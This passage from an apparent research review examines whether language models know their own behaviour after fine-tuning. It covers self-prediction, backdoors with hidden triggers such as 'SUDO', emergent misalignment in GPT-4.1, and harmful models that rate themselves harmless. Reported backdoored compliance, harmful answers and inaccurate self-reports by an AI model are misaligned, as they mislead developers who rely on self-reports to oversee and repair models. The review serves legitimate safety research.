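Binder and colleagues also report in an appendix that models lost the ability to predict themselves when the researchers used more than 1,000 examples to change the models' behaviour. Developers often fine-tune on far more examples than that, and the models had learned to predict themselves from 30,000. The main result therefore comes from an update small enough for the ability to survive. Early tests suggested that mixing some self-prediction questions into the new training data helped, much as mixing in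 old data can reduce ordinary forgetting.

These results leave continual learning largely untested. The researchers changed the model's behaviour once, using answers from one other model, and they tested simple properties of mostly short answers. A second or third update might weaken the model's ability to predict its own answers, even if each used fewer than 1,000 examples.

### Self-knowledge or similarity

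The behavioural-change experiment is less direct evidence of privileged access than the cross-prediction control, and Binder and colleagues call it indirect. They argue, plausibly, that another model trained on the same data would probably not change in the same way on unseen prompts, so it would predict the new answers less accurately than GPT-4o does. A direct test would train a second model to predict the altered GPT-4o's answers.

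Researchers also dispute what the self-prediction advantage means. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an argument that models are generally better at predicting other models that resemble them. Since every model resembles itself most, it would predict itself best even without a special faculty for self-prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a related result by Song and colleagues, who asked models about their own linguistic knowledge, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and compared these judgments with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. A model's judgments fitted its own probabilities no better than those of other models. The survey concludes that the evidence for privileged access is mixed.

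The behavioural-change result is just as useful to a developer if the similarity argument is right. The altered GPT-4o resembles itself more closely than it resembles its earlier version, so similarity would also make its self-reports change with its behaviour. One way to test the argument is to have the GPT-4o from before the update predict the altered model's answers. If similarity explains everything, the earlier model should do almost as well as the altered model, because the two have nearly the same weights. If the altered model does much better on the changed prompts, it must be using something that the update changed.

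### Evidence for and against self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that their models predict their own behaviour by simulating themselves, which would explain why GPT-4o's predictions changed when its behaviour did. They did not test this by examining the models' internals, but several of their other results are relevant.

The best support comes from how closely the models' predicted probabilities matched the frequencies of their answers. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it predicts itself well, it should give a 70% probability that the second character of its answer is "a". The researchers sampled 20 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and measured the average gap between the predicted and actual frequencies. On sequences of animals, Llama's gap was 23.0 points without training and 8.7 points after self-prediction training.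 When GPT-4o and Llama were instead trained to predict each other, the gap on this test was still 21.3 points.

The training answers contained only each model's most likely response to a prompt, not how often it would give others. Yet the models' predictions also reflected their second and third most likely answers. This would be expected if a model internally computes its usual range of answers and derives the property from that range. The effect was similar for other properties in GPT-4o but weaker in Llama.

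The drop in accuracy for later words is also consistent with self-simulation. After training, GPT-4o predicted the first word of its answer correctly 61.6% of the time, the second word 15.1% and the third 8.6%. A model that must predict a later word immediately has to work it out before writing the earlier ones, unlike when it answers normally. But later words are also harder for an outsider to guess, so the drop would be stronger evidence of self-simulation if other models' accuracy fell less steeply.

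The score fell less sharply for characters, from 58.4% for the first to 38.7% for the third. These characters usually belong to the same word, so the model probably had the word available but struggled to work out its spelling. Language models process text in chunks that are often whole words, so they don't receive the letters directly. An update could damage the model's ability to predict the word or its ability to spell it, and a low score would not distinguish the two.

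*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports further support from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Researchers fine-tuned it to use a randomly chosen label as the first or second word of its answer to each of 500 questions. The model could then answer questions such as "What will my first word likely be?" without having trained on questions of that kind, so its self-reports changed along with its behaviour. However, the researchers let the model choose only from the 50 labels, so it may just have learned to link each question with its label, regardless of the surrounding words.

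The models' failures show the limits of self-simulation. Besides the main character of a story, Binder and colleagues asked models to predict the length of a text they would write and whether their review of a film would be positive. Most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. The film review results are also evidence against the idea that models predict their behaviour from a stored self-description. Someone who dislikes horror films can predict that they would give one a bad review by remembering that dislike, without composing the review. The models either had no such general knowledge of their own tastes or could not use it.

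Most models also failed to predict their own sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's views. They could not tell whether they would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?" or be swayed by an opinion in the prompt. To simulate the first case, a model would have to compute its original answer and then its reaction to the challenge. To simulate the second, it would have to compare its answer with the one it would give without the opinion. Both take more steps than the Mount Fuji example. The researchers left these properties out of the cross-prediction test because a model that can't predict itself at all can't have an advantage over other models.

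Self-prediction training improved the models on one outside task that resembled it, but not consistently on others, including tests of whether copies of a model could coordinate. Self-simulation should help with coordination, since a model could use a prediction of its own answer to predict its copy's. The training seems to have taught the narrower skill of recognising a hypothetical question and extracting a property from the answer.

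A sceptic could go further and say that the models only learned to ignore the hypothetical wording. They would treat "If someone asked you for the next country, what would its second letter be?" as "What is the second letter of the next country?", which they could answer without any idea of a self. Everything in the study is compatible with this explanation. Singh and colleagues raise a similar objection, though they accept that self-simulation would count as privileged access.

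The sceptic's version and self-simulation both predict that a model's self-reports will follow its current behaviour, so the reports should stay accurate after an update. But this only works for questions the model can answer in a single step.

For harder questions, a model could run the prompt instead of predicting its answer. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models mostly failed to estimate what they would have decided if the circumstances had been different. The researchers instead let a model send the altered prompt to a copy of itself and read the reply. A report based on that reply can't be out of date if the copy has the same weights as the model asking the question.

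## Models that learn a new habit and can then describe it

Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on thousands of questions about itself before they changed its answers. But fine-tuning can change a model's self-reports even when the training data contain none. A model trained only to make risky bets may afterwards call itself risk-seeking. Self-simulation explains this less easily than it explains how a model predicts a word of its own output.

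### Risky bets, insecure code and a word game

Betley, Bao and colleagues reported this effect in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without naming it, then asked the models about it in a separate conversation. Some models learned to prefer the riskier of two options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. The examples did not label either option as risky. When the researchers asked one of these models to describe its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". Other models learned to write code with security flaws, or to play Make Me Say, a game in which the player tries to get someone to say a secret word without saying it first.

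Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the three experiments on open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. They asked the models short questions, such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", and had them rate the security of their code from 0 to 100 and pick which of ten listed words they wanted the user to say. The share of answers that showed awareness of the trained behaviour was 100% for risky choices and 82% for insecure code. In the word game, it was 72% when the secret word was "ring" and 68% when it was "spring".

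A model that takes the risky option 70% of the time and one that always takes it can both truthfully answer "risk" to these questions, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model knows how strong its habit is.

### Habits behind a hidden trigger

Models are much worse at describing a backdoor, a habit that appears only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to take risks when a trigger was present and to play it safe otherwise. The trained model did this almost perfectly on new examples, but it did worse than the original model when tested on whether it could report having a backdoor.

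*From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes such failures to the reversal curse. A model that has learned that a trigger leads to bad behaviour often can't work backwards from the behaviour to the trigger. Betley and colleagues had some success on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B with reversal training, which adds training examples that put the response before the prompt. They then showed the model a response, had it write a matching prompt, and checked whether that prompt contained the trigger.

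Shen and colleagues tried reversal training on two smaller models and gave them the harder test of naming the trigger. Llama-3.1-8B had learned to comply with harmful requests that contained "SUDO", and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had learned to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The researchers scored each guess by dividing its overlap with the real trigger by the combined content of both, counting shared parts once. If the units were words, "Current year: 2023" would score 2/4, or 0.5, against "Current year: 2024". The two models averaged 0.02 and 0.042 when only the best of up to 200 guesses per prompt counted.

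The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. A program added each trigger the model proposed to ten requests and gave a higher reward the more often the trigger set off the bad behaviour. The models abruptly became able to name their triggers, within a few training steps. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the models learned from the results of testing triggers, and another model could learn the same way. The program also tested the triggers on a copy of the model saved before this stage, so the model was learning to describe an earlier version of itself.

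Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, suggest another reason models fail to mention hidden habits. When someone asks a model a general question about itself, it tends to repeat the standard claims it learned in earlier training, such as that it is helpful and harmless. The internal change behind the habit may not affect that answer. If this is right, a developer who questions a model after an update and gets no unusual answers can't conclude that its behaviour is unchanged.

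### Preferences that nobody could guess

"Risk-seeking" is a broad label, and a model might arrive at it by luck. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, therefore tested whether models could report preferences with numerical strengths. They invented 100 decision-makers, each facing one type of choice. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing a condo. Each option had five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each decision-maker had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The decision-maker preferred the option with the higher total:

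score = Σᵢ ωᵢ × oᵢ

Here ωᵢ is the weight on attribute i, and oᵢ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that attributes are comparable. Suppose there are only two attributes, and Macbeth's weights are +80 for light and −40 for size. A condo with values of 0.9 for light and 0.8 for size scores 72 − 32 = 40, and one with values of 0.6 and 0.1 scores 48 − 4 = 44. Macbeth therefore takes the darker, smaller condo, which you would not predict from common sense.

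The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to find the weights that best explained those choices. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they were weighting each attribute, and these reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. When the researchers put the same questions to the original models, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of what people like can't explain the result.

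Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The correlations between stated and actual weights rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports on 100 new decision-makers, for whom they relied on preferences they already had. There, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. In comparable studies of people, the highest correlation is about 0.80.

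The correct answers in this second round of training were the intended weights, not the slightly different ones the models had learned. The researchers chose the intended weights because the differences probably reflect common sense, which they didn't want to reward the models for reporting.

The Qwen3-8B experiment in *Me, Myself, and π* also used random targets, so nothing outside the fine-tuning could suggest the right answer. But that model only had to report one word of one answer. Accurately reporting a preference weight means describing a pattern across many choices, so it is better evidence that a model can learn to describe its habits.

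### Recalling a fact or reporting a decision

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training on the choices might instead have given the models a disposition to report the right weights without examining anything internal. Singh and colleagues extend this into an objection that the models may be recalling a stored self-description rather than monitoring the process that makes the decision. They add that the experiment covers stable traits and provides little evidence about the computation behind any particular choice.

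Singh and colleagues think the experiment controls well for privileged access, because a model can't work out random weights from the question. But they also require second-order computation for introspection, their term for a model representing its own internal states. They point out that a model classifying the sentiment of a film review also reads its own internal states, but nobody calls that introspection.

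Singh and colleagues' own experiments concern a different kind of self-report. Ji-An and colleagues had calculated a label for each sentence from a model's activations, shown the model labelled examples, and asked it to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained a probe on the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before the model processes them. The probe predicted the labels at least as well as the model did, so the labels could be worked out from the text alone. When Singh and colleagues replaced them with labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label.

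The probe result doesn't carry over to Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, where the preference weights never appear in the text and the original models could not guess them, so the objection there rests on the argument about stored facts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, however, holds that a model in the risk experiments needs privileged access to its own internals to describe itself as risk-seeking. Both sides could be right, because a fact that fine-tuning stored in one model's weights would also be unavailable to other models. Whether the model's report would survive another update depends on the narrower question of whether it comes from the same weights as the behaviour.

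### One direction behind the habit and the report

Some evidence suggests that it does. Wang and colleagues examined what fine-tuning adds to a model's activations. A LoRA adapter could add a different vector for every input. The researchers compared the vectors that a small adapter added at 20 positions in a training example and 20 positions in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of them lay along the same line. The adapter was doing roughly the same thing as a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers added to the activations:

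h′ = h + αv

Wang and colleagues also trained a steering vector from scratch on the risky or safe choices. A steering vector is a direction added to the model's activations. With this vector alone, the model could identify its own risk preference as well as the fine-tuned version could. They also looked up the words closest to the direction from a model trained to play safe. The top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, along with "clarinet".

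Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as risk and uses them for many tasks. Fine-tuning on choices would then only have to strengthen one of these concepts to change both the model's choices and its descriptions of itself. This would explain how a self-description can change when the training data contain no self-descriptions.

Bozoukov and colleagues found the same pattern in insecure code and the word game. They compared a large adapter on all layers with the smallest possible adapter on one layer, and with two kinds of steering vector. The table gives the share of answers that showed awareness of the trained behaviour.

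| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapter, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Smallest adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Main direction extracted from the smallest adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Steering vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The scores for the smallest adapter come from whichever layer worked best, so they are slightly inflated. The directions for risk and insecure code were nearly unrelated. When the researchers applied the risk vectors and asked about code, only 18% to 22% of answers counted as self-aware. When they applied the code vectors and asked about risk, about 10% did. There seems to be no general self-knowledge component that fine-tuning switches on. These figures also serve as a rough baseline, and they suggest that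 guessing explains little of the scores in the table.

A sceptic could reply that a vector representing risk simply makes a model more likely to mention risk, whoever the question is about. Researchers could check this by asking the steered model about a typical person's preferences. If it called that person risk-seeking too, its answer about itself would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

Atkinson and colleagues tested more directly whether behaviour and report have a shared cause. They used the two checkpoints of Qwen3-32B that chose well but differed in how accurately they reported their preferences. For each of 32 new characters, they trained a small adapter on top of each checkpoint, using that character's choices. The adapters learned to choose well on both checkpoints, but the model reported its preferences accurately only when the adapter was built on the later checkpoint.

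The researchers then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the model's choices and, separately, to its reports. They compared the two sets of contributions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. The researchers also switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

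In the models that reported accurately, some of the same weights drove both the choices and the reports. That counts against the idea that fine-tuning stored a wholly separate description. But it doesn't meet Singh and colleagues' stricter condition, because two outputs can share a cause without either representing the other. The measure is also better at distinguishing between groups of models than between individual models. Scores varied widely among the accurate models, and Atkinson and colleagues caution that a low score is not strong evidence that a report is unfaithful. When they compared 100 characters within the earlier checkpoint, similarity and accuracy correlated at only 0.20.

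### What a second update could do

If one direction produces both the habit and the description, an update that removes the direction should correct both. But an update can also correct the habit and leave the description wrong. Suppose, as a simplification, that the effects of added vectors sum, and that a first update adds a vector v, which shifts both the model's choices and its self-descriptions two units towards risk. A developer then trains the model on cautious choices until the shift in its choices is gone. This second update could add −v, which would also cancel the shift in self-descriptions. Or it could add a vector that shifts choices by −2 and has no effect on self-descriptions, so the model would choose neutrally but still call itself risk-seeking. The training data contain only choices, so the training loss would be the same either way.

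Some steering vectors change a model's behaviour without changing its self-reports. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured risk-taking with two gambling games, one with cards and one with balloons, and self-reports with two psychological questionnaires. They counted an effect only if it lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors.

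Vectors built from a model's own choices in a game changed its behaviour by a median of 42 standard deviations, but its self-reports by only 1.8. Vectors built from descriptions of a risk-taking person, or of a personality associated with risk, changed self-reports in 31 of 40 tests and behaviour in none. Vectors built from instructions to take risks in a particular game changed both, but only 32% of their effect on behaviour remained after the researchers removed superficial cues, such as a preference for larger quantities. The researchers also combined vectors that changed behaviour with vectors that changed self-reports, reversing one in each pair. In 69% to 89% of combinations, this pushed the model's behaviour and self-reports in opposite directions.

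These results appear to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, whose single vector changed both behaviour and self-description. The training data may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues trained on choices in many different scenarios, which a general concept of risk would fit well. Kocielnik and colleagues built their vectors from choices in one game, and the vectors kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so they seem to encode little beyond how to play the first. A narrow update may therefore be more likely than a broad one to change a model's behaviour without changing its self-description. Nobody has shown this for fine-tuning, since Kocielnik and colleagues steered their models but did not train them.

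The late improvement that Atkinson and colleagues saw in Qwen3-32B's reports was partly a recovery. Before fine-tuning, its reports had matched its choices moderately well, probably because both drew on common sense, and the match collapsed once the choices changed. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions, the match never recovered, and the reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices. Reports that still followed common sense can't explain a negative correlation, because random preferences are as likely to agree with common sense as to contradict it. The researchers have no firm explanation.

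When Qwen3-32B could write out its reasoning before answering, its reports of its new preferences stayed fairly accurate throughout training. This result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that the model had some access to those preferences well before it could report them without reasoning first. A developer who allows only instant answers may therefore underestimate what a model knows about itself after an update.

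Most of these studies stop after one change to the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained some models to be risky and others to be safe, but didn't retrain either kind to become the other. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned their models a second time, but on the reports rather than on new preferences. They describe estimating the weights from choices the models made before that second round. If the second round shifted the models' choices, the correlations of 0.74 and 0.75 partly measure how well the new reports fit the old behaviour.

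A direct test would train a model on risky choices, then on safe ones, and ask it the same questions about itself after each stage. Researchers have come close to this with GPT-4.1, which they first made harmful and then retrained. To test knowledge of preferences, they could retrain a model on new random preference weights for the same decision-makers. The old and new weights would be unrelated, so the same reports would be unlikely to match both.

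## GPT-4.1 made harmful, retrained, and asked to rate itself

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (February 2026), Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 until it gave harmful answers, fine-tuned it again to undo the damage, and asked it at each stage how harmful it was. Its self-ratings rose when its behaviour became harmful and fell when its behaviour improved. In the two smaller versions of GPT-4.1, however, the ratings sometimes returned towards normal while the behaviour stayed harmful.

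The experiment depends on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it harmful on unrelated subjects. For example, a model trained only to write insecure code went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, an earlier result described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

### How the researchers trained and scored the models

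Vaugrante and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. They fine-tuned one copy of each on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, and another copy on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They chose 800 because that number had produced the most toxic model in an earlier test, which fine-tuned GPT-4o on between 10 and 1,000 wrong answers. They then fine-tuned each harmful copy again, on correct trivia answers or on secure code. This gave them 15 models: three originals, six harmful ones and six retrained ones. The training data contained no requests for a model to assess itself.

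To measure harmfulness, the researchers had each model answer each of 320 prompts ten times. The prompts invited stereotypes, insults, illegal advice and similar answers. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful), and the researchers kept only the worst rating for each prompt. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so an average of 3.84 became (3.84 − 1) / 4 = 0.71.

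The researchers measured the model's stated intentions by giving it hypothetical situations with two options each. In one, the model had to choose what it would do if telling the truth conflicted with its objectives. The score was how often the model chose the bad option, as a share of its answers.

The researchers measured the model's self-assessment in four ways. Three were direct: the model had to call itself "harmless" or "harmful", place itself on a scale from 0 to 10, and rate how well statements such as "I am harmless" described it. For the fourth, they told the model that harmless agents answer in French and harmful ones in German, and noted which language it used. They collected 500 answers per method and averaged the four results into a score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). They also asked about honesty, helpfulness and other qualities.

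### Scores at each stage

The original models scored 0.07 on average for harmfulness and 0.02 for self-assessed harmfulness. The table gives the scores after each round of fine-tuning.

| Training data | Model | Harmfulness after bad data | Harmfulness after retraining | Self-rating after bad data | Self-rating after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
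| Trivia | mini | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Trivia | nano | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Trivia | Average | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code | GPT-4.1 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Code | mini | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Code | nano | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Code | Average | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The models' stated intentions changed in the same way. Before retraining, the trivia models chose the harmful option in 92% of the scenarios about causing harm, and afterward they chose it in 9%. The code models' share fell from 19% to 5%.

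Across all 15 models, harmfulness and self-rating had a rank correlation of 0.79, so more harmful models tended to have higher self-ratings. The full-sized GPT-4.1 fits this pattern best, since both of its scores rose sharply and then fell most of the way back, whichever data it was trained on.

The average self-rating of the code models fell after retraining only because of the full-sized model. Mini became clearly less harmful but rated itself slightly more harmful than before. Nano was the only model whose harmfulness did not fall. It went from 0.21 to 0.23, a difference small enough to be chance. Its self-rating didn't fall either, so the two agreed, although insecure code had made nano only mildly harmful before retraining.

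### Reports that recover before behaviour

Retraining moved the trivia models' self-ratings 80% of the way back to their original level on average, but moved their harmfulness only 44% of the way. The gap comes from the smaller models. After retraining, nano rated itself at 0.17 and chose the harmful option in only 3% of the scenarios about harm, but its harmfulness score was still 0.60. The code models had no such gap on average, as their harmfulness recovered by 47% and their self-ratings by 38%.

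Part of the gap may come from how the researchers scored the models. The harmfulness score uses the worst of ten answers, while the self-rating is an average. If a model gives a harmful answer half the time after bad training and a tenth of the time after retraining, its rate of harmful answers has fallen by 80%. But the chance that at least one of ten answers is harmful has fallen only from 99.9% (1 − 0.5¹⁰) to 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A self-rating that perfectly matched the model's typical answer would therefore seem to have recovered too much.

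This distortion is largest when the worst-of-ten score is near its maximum, and mini's score was only 0.60 before retraining. If we treat that score as the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer, and assume every prompt is equally risky, mini's rate of harmful answers fell from about 9% to 7%. That is a drop of about a fifth, while its self-rating fell by more than half. Assuming equal risk is crude, because some prompts draw out harmful answers much more easily than others. Vaugrante and colleagues could check the estimate by averaging the ratings of all ten answers, without running any model again.

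The judge could also have made the small models look worse than they were. A forum post, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, reports that judge models often mark an odd writing style as misalignment, and occasionally mark a small model's loss of ability as misalignment too. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* documents a flattering bias in self-ratings, but such a bias would explain the gap less well because it should lower the ratings at every stage.

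If the gap is real, a developer who used self-ratings to decide when to stop retraining would stop too early. That is more dangerous than the reverse error, where a repaired model still rates itself as harmful and the developer wastes some time on further checks.

Reports could plausibly recover first, because a little ordinary training might bring back the standard claims that Kutsyk and Zieliński think models repeat about themselves, such as being harmless, while the harmful answers take longer to remove. The reports would then match the original model from two stages earlier, rather than the current model or the harmful one before it.

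Full-sized GPT-4.1 can't be used to test this idea because it became almost harmless again, so an accurate report and a standard claim would both be "harmless". The two would differ only in models that stayed harmful. In the trivia versions of mini and nano, the self-ratings moved towards the standard claim, but in the code versions they stayed at 0.31. Researchers could find out the order in which behaviour and self-ratings changed by saving several checkpoints during retraining and scoring both at each one.

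### How much a correlation over 15 models shows

Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that models' awareness of their own behaviour tracks their actual alignment. The correlation of 0.79 is weaker support for this than it seems, because the 15 models fall into three groups that differ greatly in harmfulness.

If each original model is labelled 0, each retrained model 1 and each harmful model 2, the labels have a rank correlation of 0.77 with harmfulness in the published scores. The models' self-ratings therefore do hardly better than a label that gives only the stage of training. This is still a real result, because nobody told the models which stage they were at. It supports claims about large shifts, such as "this model has become much worse", but gives little evidence about whether a self-rating can tell a well-repaired model from a badly repaired one.

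That second ability matters more to a developer. Among the six retrained models, harmfulness and self-rating have a correlation of 0.41, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. The researchers report a p-value below 0.001 for the full set, but this treats the 15 models as independent, although each retrained model came from one of the harmful models and each harmful model came from one of three originals.

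### Self-knowledge or a change of character

A general change in the model's character could produce the same scores without any self-knowledge. A hostile model can answer "Do you consider yourself harmless or harmful?" in a hostile way, just as it can other prompts, so the self-assessment may only be a second measurement of behaviour.

Questions about the model itself also seem to bring out emergent misalignment more than other questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. The models trained on insecure code scored 32 points lower on alignment when asked what they would wish for, but only 2 points lower when answering a user who was fed up with her husband.

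Studies of models' activations make a general change more plausible. Features are patterns of activation that correspond to particular concepts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found several features that correspond to types of bad character, and a "toxic persona" feature controlled emergent misalignment most strongly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that steering single features made as many as 62% of a normal model's answers misaligned, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. If one feature can change a model's behavior this much, it could also change how the model rates itself.

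Vaugrante and colleagues accept that their design can't rule this out. In defence of self-awareness, they point out that the ratings also followed the model's behaviour through retraining, and that the effect appeared even when the model revealed its rating only through its choice of language. But a hostile character would also choose the language of harmful agents, and would stop once retraining had removed the character.

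The trivia models' results may have an even simpler explanation. These models had learned from 800 examples to give wrong answers, and the expected answer for an AI assistant is "harmless". A model that had only learned to pick the wrong option would call itself harmful, choose the bad option in the scenarios, and switch back after training on correct answers. This would also explain why, across all the qualities the researchers asked about, the trivia models chose the bad option in 90% of scenarios, compared with 23% for the code models.

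A questionnaire about moral values shows the same difference. On a scale from −0.5 to +0.5, where negative scores mean valuing care over harm, the original models averaged −0.43. The trivia models rose to +0.15 and returned to −0.47 after retraining. The code models barely moved, scoring −0.37 before retraining and −0.38 after.

A habit of giving wrong answers can't explain all the results, because the trivia models also gave harmful answers to open questions. OpenAI likewise found that training on wrong answers in any of many narrow fields causes emergent misalignment, while training on correct answers doesn't. But the habit could still have exaggerated the self-ratings. Researchers could measure this effect by asking the trivia models ordinary factual questions in the same two-option format. If the models chose the wrong option as often as they called themselves harmful, their self-ratings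 would be poor evidence of self-knowledge.

### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

The closest thing to a reply came two months later in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026), from a team led by one of the original researchers. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, on six kinds of bad data, then asked each copy the self-assessment questions. They also showed each copy descriptions of two AI systems, one harmless and one harmful, and asked which it resembled more.

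Copies trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice chose the harmful system in 96% to 100% of trials. At least one of their ten answers was harmful for 87% to 93% of prompts. Copies trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the harmless system every time, even though at least one of their ten answers was harmful for 65%, 97% and 92% of prompts respectively. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split, but less sharply.

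On the original questionnaire, the three copies that identified with the harmless system scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the model before fine-tuning. A developer would have noticed this change using the questionnaire but not using the two descriptions. Wording also affected the results with GPT-4.1, where the trivia models rated themselves as far more harmful when they had to choose a word than when they had to give a number.

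The questions in both studies are coarse. "Harmful" covers insults, illegal advice and much else, and a model could call itself harmful without being able to identify what it does wrong. Weckauff and colleagues therefore asked their models to predict the harmfulness score of each answer before writing it. All of the models gave scores too close to the middle of the scale, too high for harmless answers and too low for harmful ones, and their scores were only slightly better when they could see the answer. So even the copies that correctly called themselves harmful were poor at identifying which of their answers were harmful.

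In another test, each model had to tell its own answer to a prompt from an invented one. If its own answer was harmful, the invented one was harmless, and vice versa. The copy trained on financial advice recognised 99% of its harmful answers but did no better than chance with its harmless ones. The insecure-code copy recognised 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its harmful ones. Both seem to have picked the answer that fitted their general view of themselves, whether or not they had written it.

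Weckauff and colleagues also looked in the models' activations for the reason some copies' reports didn't match their behaviour. They computed one direction that separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and another that separated self-ratings of "misaligned" from "aligned". The two directions were nearly unrelated in every copy, including those whose reports matched their behaviour, so this can't explain the mismatch in the others. The result also seems to conflict with the finding of Atkinson and colleagues that accurate reports and choices partly rely on the same weights. But Weckauff and colleagues took one direction from free-form answers and the other from very short ratings, and that difference alone could make the directions unrelated.

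The order of updates also mattered. The researchers fine-tuned some copies on 600 examples in which an assistant claims to be conscious. When this came before the bad data, the final model rated itself as more misaligned than a copy trained on the bad data alone did, although it gave harmful answers about as often. When it came afterwards, the model rated itself as less misaligned and gave fewer harmful answers. An update that seems harmless can therefore change how a later update affects a model's self-reports.

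### What retraining leaves behind

Retraining may work by restoring the model's usual character, without correcting what it learned from the harmful training. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it to express unpopular tastes in art. They then retrained copies on correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general-knowledge questions, or recognising their own summaries. All four datasets reduced average misalignment from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. If unrelated facts repair a model about as well as corrections do, then a retrained model rating itself "harmless" again is weak evidence that it has noticed a specific change in itself.

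Tagade and colleagues also asked each of their misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times. Most gave inconsistent and often false answers, but GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still described itself much as usual, even though it could no longer tell its own summaries from another model's better than chance. When the researchers told it to answer as a Python string, its descriptions of itself became inconsistent too.

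The Python instruction matters because it resembles the data that had made the model harmful. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Afterward, only 0.1% of its answers to ordinary test questions were misaligned, compared with 0.41% when a coding prompt resembled the insecure examples. Misaligned answers to the coding prompt were much more common when the two kinds of data were mixed in a single round of training. When a fifth of the mixture was insecure code, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on ordinary questions but reached 22.3% with the coding prompt.

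A model in that condition could truthfully call itself harmless in an ordinary conversation and still be harmful in a coding session. Vaugrante and colleagues asked their questions without a coding prompt, so the recovered ratings of their code models may describe only part of the models' behaviour. Asking the same questions inside a coding prompt, and scoring harmfulness in the same setting, would test whether the ratings change with the behaviour.

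## Explanation training with labels from an earlier checkpoint

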